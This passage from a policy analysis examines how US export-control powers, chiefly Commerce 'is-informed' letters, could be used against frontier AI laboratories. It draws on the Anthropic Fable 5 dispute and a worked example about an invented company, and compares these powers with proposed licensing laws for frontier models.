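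Anthropic had shown it was willing to sue the government. On March 9, after the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk, it filed a complaint calling the administration's actions "unprecedented and unlawful" (Fortune, 2026). The case was still in court seven months later. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit had let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic was asking the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

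The two disputes also called for different tactics. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways Anthropic refused to allow, while Commerce wanted a better safeguard, which Anthropic could build in days. A laboratory that expects to need BIS licenses for its foreign staff and overseas data centers has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. If it sued and lost, the government could also use the precedent against it in later disputes.

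If a developer negotiates, however, no court rules on the limits of the government's power, so the government can ask for more in the next round. A lawsuit makes more sense if talks fail, or if the order would keep engineers away from a training run for so long that the delay would hurt the developer more than losing the government's goodwill. Anthropic faced neither situation in June.

### What Congress can do

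Members of Congress can demand an explanation of an order by letter or at a hearing, but neither can cancel it. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18, and members questioned the head of BIS in person in July. These questions produced useful admissions, including that the order had not gone through an interagency review.

The bills before Congress in 2026 would mostly widen BIS's powers. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency clearer authority over foreign use of models, and sponsors introduced another bill on rented chips two weeks after the order. A member who objects to what happened to Anthropic would need a bill that limits BIS's powers.

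Congress could amend section 4821 to let a company bring an ordinary APA claim against a letter addressed to it. A judge could then decide whether the evidence supported the order, and could review secret material in private. Officials would object that lawsuits would slow them down in an emergency. To address this, Congress could have letters take effect at once but expire after, say, 60 days unless BIS published a rule or explained its reasons to a court.

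A smaller change would be to require notice to Congress. Section 4821 already requires the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the EAR, and to explain the reasons for the amendment. An is-informed letter applies the regulations without amending them, so Commerce can probably send one without telling either committee. Extending this requirement to letters that restrict an American company's own staff would at least stop the government from halting a project without Congress knowing.

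Any of these bills would need the signature of a president whose own officials use the power, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. ECRA does not need to be renewed, so the President does not have to act to keep the present rules.

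## Combining the powers against one laboratory: a worked example

Courts rarely rule on an export order within six months, so a laboratory that receives one has to plan for it to stay in force for at least that long. An official who wanted to stop a training run would use several powers at once, because each one alone leaves the laboratory an easy way to continue. The example below applies them together to an invented American company, Ridgeway, which obeys every order it receives.

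| Feature | Ridgeway |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,500, of whom 375 are foreign persons |
| Nationality of the foreign persons | 120 Chinese, 90 Indian, 45 Canadian, 40 British, 80 others |
| Team running the training | 60, of whom 21 are foreign persons |
| Computing power | 80% in Texas and Ohio, 20% in Norway and Malaysia |
| Revenue | $12 billion a year, 40% of it from abroad |
| Cash | $15 billion |
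| Training run | 120 days on the Texas chips, with 50 days done |

### What the officials do

Officials begin by sending Ridgeway an is-informed letter, which requires a license to share the unfinished model's weights, the private training code or the unpublished training methods with foreign persons of any nationality. Lutnick's June letter, by contrast, named two finished models. Ridgeway can't avoid the requirement by renaming the model, because the code and methods would be the same.

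Restricting an unreleased model is also legally safer for the government than restricting Fable 5. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software. That argument was already weak for a model whose weights were never public, and Ridgeway could not make it at all for a model that no outsider has used.

BIS then leaves Ridgeway's staff license applications unanswered. This works better than refusing them, because Ridgeway could appeal a refusal.

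The letter also keeps the new model out of Ridgeway's data centers in Norway and Malaysia, since copying weights there is an export. Officials also require a license for new chips going to those sites. According to National Law Review, the November chip rule lets BIS impose this requirement by notifying a single company, but only if the chips might go to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies from China and similar countries. Ridgeway has no such customers, so BIS would have to cite military intelligence again or publish a new rule removing the favorable treatment of American companies.

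Finally, officials warn Ridgeway's lawyers that BIS will seek a temporary denial order if it finds any careless release. BIS would struggle to show that a compliant company is about to break the law, so in this example it never issues the order.

### Day 1, day 30 and day 180

| Day | What happens | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commerce imposes a license requirement by letter | Binds Ridgeway at once | Settled law |
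| 1 | Commerce applies it to every nationality on military intelligence grounds | Stands until Commerce or a court lifts it | Disputed law |
| 1 | Foreign engineers lose the training code and methods | Their work on the run stops | Settled law, if the letter is valid |
| 1 | Foreign engineers lose the weights | Their work on the model stops | Disputed law |
| 1 | Citizens and permanent residents keep training | Goes on | Settled law |
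| 30 | BIS has not answered the staff applications | Foreign engineers stay off the run | Practical effect |
| 30 | The run is about 15 days behind | Slows | Practical effect |
| 30 | New chips for Norway and Malaysia wait for licenses | Overseas expansion stops | Disputed law |
| 30 | Ridgeway also takes foreign engineers off older private code | Other projects slow | Practical effect |
| 180 | The run has finished, on day 99 instead of day 70 | Slowed, but did not stop | Practical effect |
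| 180 | Americans who prove their status use the new model | Goes on | Settled law |
| 180 | Foreign customers cannot use the new model | Foreign release stops | Disputed law |
| 180 | Foreign customers still use the older models | Goes on | Settled law |

The letter arrives in the evening, and by morning Ridgeway has a list of the 375 foreign engineers it affects. The company pauses the run for two days while it changes who can open the code and weights. Leaving an engineer's password active by mistake would not necessarily break the law, because BIS has said, according to Harvard Law Review, that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The engineers could probably also legally start compiled programs without seeing any code, but Ridgeway's lawyers tell them not to, because being wrong about this could lead to criminal charges.

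On day 6 the run crashes. The three people who best understand the network linking the chips are all on work visas. They can tell their colleagues what they remember but can't look at the new error reports, and the Americans need nine days to restart the run. The smaller team also takes longer to fix ordinary failures, so the run progresses at 80 percent of its normal speed. By day 30 it has completed about 15 days' worth of training. At that pace, it finishes on day 99, about four weeks late.

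The delay depends mostly on how long the crash lasts. If the repair took nine weeks, the run would still finish around day 153. It would be unfinished on day 180 only if the crash kept the chips idle for about three months. The result would be a de facto halt only if Ridgeway could find nobody, among its 1,125 remaining technical staff or the Americans it could hire, who could learn to run the network in that time.

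By day 30 the threat of a denial order has led Ridgeway to do more than the law requires. It has taken its foreign engineers off older products that the letter doesn't mention, because its lawyers don't want to argue about where one body of code ends and another begins.

Officials might now offer to have BIS license the engineers if Ridgeway pauses the run until the government has tested the model. But the letter delays Ridgeway by only about four weeks, so it will probably refuse a longer pause unless it expects a denial order, which could cost it about $2.4 billion in foreign sales over 180 days.

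After day 99, Ridgeway still has to test and adjust the model. It had planned six weeks for this but needs ten, because 16 of its 40 safety testers are foreign persons. It releases the model in the United States on day 169. By then it has had more than five months to build a system for checking customers' nationality.

The foreign engineers also lose a tool for their other work. Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, reports two estimates of how much Mythos sped up Anthropic's research. Employees informally estimated about four times, and an outside estimate was 1.55 times. If Ridgeway's new model made every engineer 1.55 times as productive, denying it to a quarter of them would reduce the company's potential output by about 9 percent. At four times, the loss would be about 19 percent. Arel calls the post low-confidence. The real loss would probably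 be smaller because, as Arel points out, staff can fall back on an older model.

### If every frontier laboratory received the letter

If Commerce sent the same letter to six laboratories of Ridgeway's size, they would file 2,250 staff applications, about four weeks' work for BIS at its 2025 rate. Most runs would finish a month or two late. A small laboratory might have to stop, especially if the larger ones hired away its American engineers.

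The legal case would be harder to make because officials would have to find the same military intelligence risk at six companies. A published rule or a 0Y521 listing would work better but take longer to prepare.

Officials would also have no good way to check whether anyone had paused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting training above a set amount of computing. The system combines chips that can enforce limits on their own use, records that follow chips from the factory to the user, and laws on who may make, buy and use the chips. The paper argues that all three are necessary. Export controls are only one of the legal measures it proposes, and it acknowledges that some of the hardware isn't ready. BIS has no power under ECRA to require such hardware in Texas, and it does not track chips sold inside the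 United States.

### Evasion and side effects

Ridgeway could open an office in London for the engineers it has taken off the run. It would need a license to send them the restricted code, so they would have to begin with published methods. They could use the chips already in Norway, though BIS might claim that starting a training run there is a change of end use and needs a license. The London office would be a poor substitute at first, because it would have less than a fifth of Ridgeway's computing power and none of its best code.

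Engineers who resign are harder to control. The letter binds Ridgeway but probably not its former employees, so trade secret law would do more to stop them from sharing what they know. Woodward and Rogoyski think controls on AI can become largely ineffective over time as experts move to wherever the pay and computing power are best. That is a risk over several years and does not affect a run that ends on day 99.

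Publishing the weights would be a quicker way to let foreign staff work on the model again. Commerce would argue that the upload was itself an unlicensed export, and no court has settled that question. Ridgeway almost certainly wouldn't publish the weights, but a laboratory close to bankruptcy might, and the order would then have led to the model's release to everyone.

The loss of the safety testers is easier to fix, because Commerce could exempt them with a second letter, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff. But safety testers see the most dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, which officials want to keep from foreigners. If officials exempt the 16 foreign testers, they will find it difficult to explain why the foreign engineer who repairs the network is too great a risk.

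Lost revenue might not slow training either. If worried customers abroad cancelled 15 percent of Ridgeway's foreign sales, it would lose $360 million over 180 days, a small part of its $15 billion in cash. The cancellations would also free the chips that served those customers. If BIS keeps new chips out of Norway, Ridgeway can send them to Texas without a license, provided it can get the electricity to run them. The restrictions on its foreign business could therefore leave it with more computing power for training at home.

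The largest laboratories can absorb much bigger losses. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. If it lost 40 percent of that revenue every quarter (Ridgeway's figure), its cash would cover the shortfall for nearly five years. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so a long loss of revenue could still force it to cut back on later models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that export restrictions like those of June could happen again and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

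Foreign rivals would gain customers, though it is hard to say how many. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised it as available without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Z.ai can't have trained its model overnight, so the order helped it market the model, not build it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before June and had other causes, such as price.

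American rivals that received no letter would gain about four weeks on Ridgeway. Arel worries about this because a careful laboratory may have a lead of only a few months, which it could otherwise use for safety work. An official who sends a letter to only one laboratory is in effect choosing which one falls behind, and people disagree about which laboratory is the most careful.

### Export law as a substitute for a licensing law

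People who defended the June order argued mainly that the government had to act fast. Loveless, an export lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, so officials who fear a leak should stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. A senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had also made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order on AI, according to sources cited by Lawrence, so the company should have expected close attention.

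A short suspension can be worthwhile even if the evidence is thin, because the government can restore access to a model but can't recall attack code that has already gone abroad. A suspension also gives defenders time. An official said that Fable 5 should stay locked down until national security agencies had hardened their own systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

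This argument is weaker in Ridgeway's case. The public cannot use an unfinished model, so the urgent dangers are that someone steals it or that it escapes from a test. Removing 375 foreign engineers might stop one of them from stealing it, but it would not stop an American thief, and it would do almost nothing to contain the model. By day 180 the emergency argument no longer applies, because officials have had six months to test the model and publish a standard.

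R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects mostly to the discretion that such a directive gives officials. The government published no criteria and acted on a third party's claim, and R Street says the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not act against. Less than two weeks before the directive, the President had cut a planned 90-day review of frontier models to 30 days and signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street argues that the directive then imposed the approval system that the executive order had disclaimed, with less process. It expects later administrations to use the same tool against any company they find inconvenient.

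The government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. That makes it harder to claim that officials were only punishing Anthropic. But it supports R Street's complaint about unwritten rules, since OpenAI had even less in writing to comply with than Anthropic did. S&P Global reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

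R Street wants predictable policy with little red tape, and does not call for a licensing law. Other critics of the order want binding rules. Transformer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it had no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a federal AI law for leaving officials with "ad hoc legal contortions". Rozenshtein writes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set meaningful standards and define a process.

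Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed such a law days before his company received the letter. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes, which need safety approval before they carry passengers. His proposal would work as follows:

- Developers would have to submit models trained with more than a set amount of computing to a qualified outside tester.
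- The tester would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks in those areas, but not for other reasons.
- The law would include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator could not block a release under that plan. A developer that disagreed with a test result could therefore release the model anyway, and officials would still have the same reason to turn to export law.

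Amodei also makes the best argument against waiting for Congress, which is that legislation can take several years, and in that time AI could go from a curiosity to something as capable as a country full of geniuses. An official with a frightening test result and no licensing law will use whatever power is available. That is a fair defense of using export law in the meantime, but the government could still publish its criteria now. As Just Security pointed out in June, Commerce could issue guidance on the threat it sees and what a company must do to remove it, which would require no new statute.

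Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on finished models but support domestic regulation. They grant that a model with strong hacking abilities could justify controls if its safeguards failed. Still, they think denying access backfires, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions. Their case for domestic rules is more convincing. China requires a security assessment and a government filing before a public launch, and developers there had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, so safety review before release evidently doesn't prevent a country from having a fast-moving AI industry.

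Reddie is more concerned with what officials are trying to control. He calls export controls a blunt tool and sees governments moving from controls on things, such as chips and weights, to controls on use. Officials increasingly ask who may use a model and for what, instead of whether it should exist. Companies then have to monitor users and judge their intentions, although the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's. His account fits the June order, which concerned access to two finished models, but a rule about users would not affect a training run that has no users yet.

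Amodei's proposal has a similar limit. Under his law, Ridgeway could finish its run on day 99, and the government could then block the model's release. He writes that more aggressive measures may become necessary if the most powerful systems start to look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into a weapon. If Congress wanted officials to be able to stop a run on day 1, it would have to give them that power expressly, set the computing threshold at which it applies, and fund inspectors who can tell what a data center in Texas is doing.
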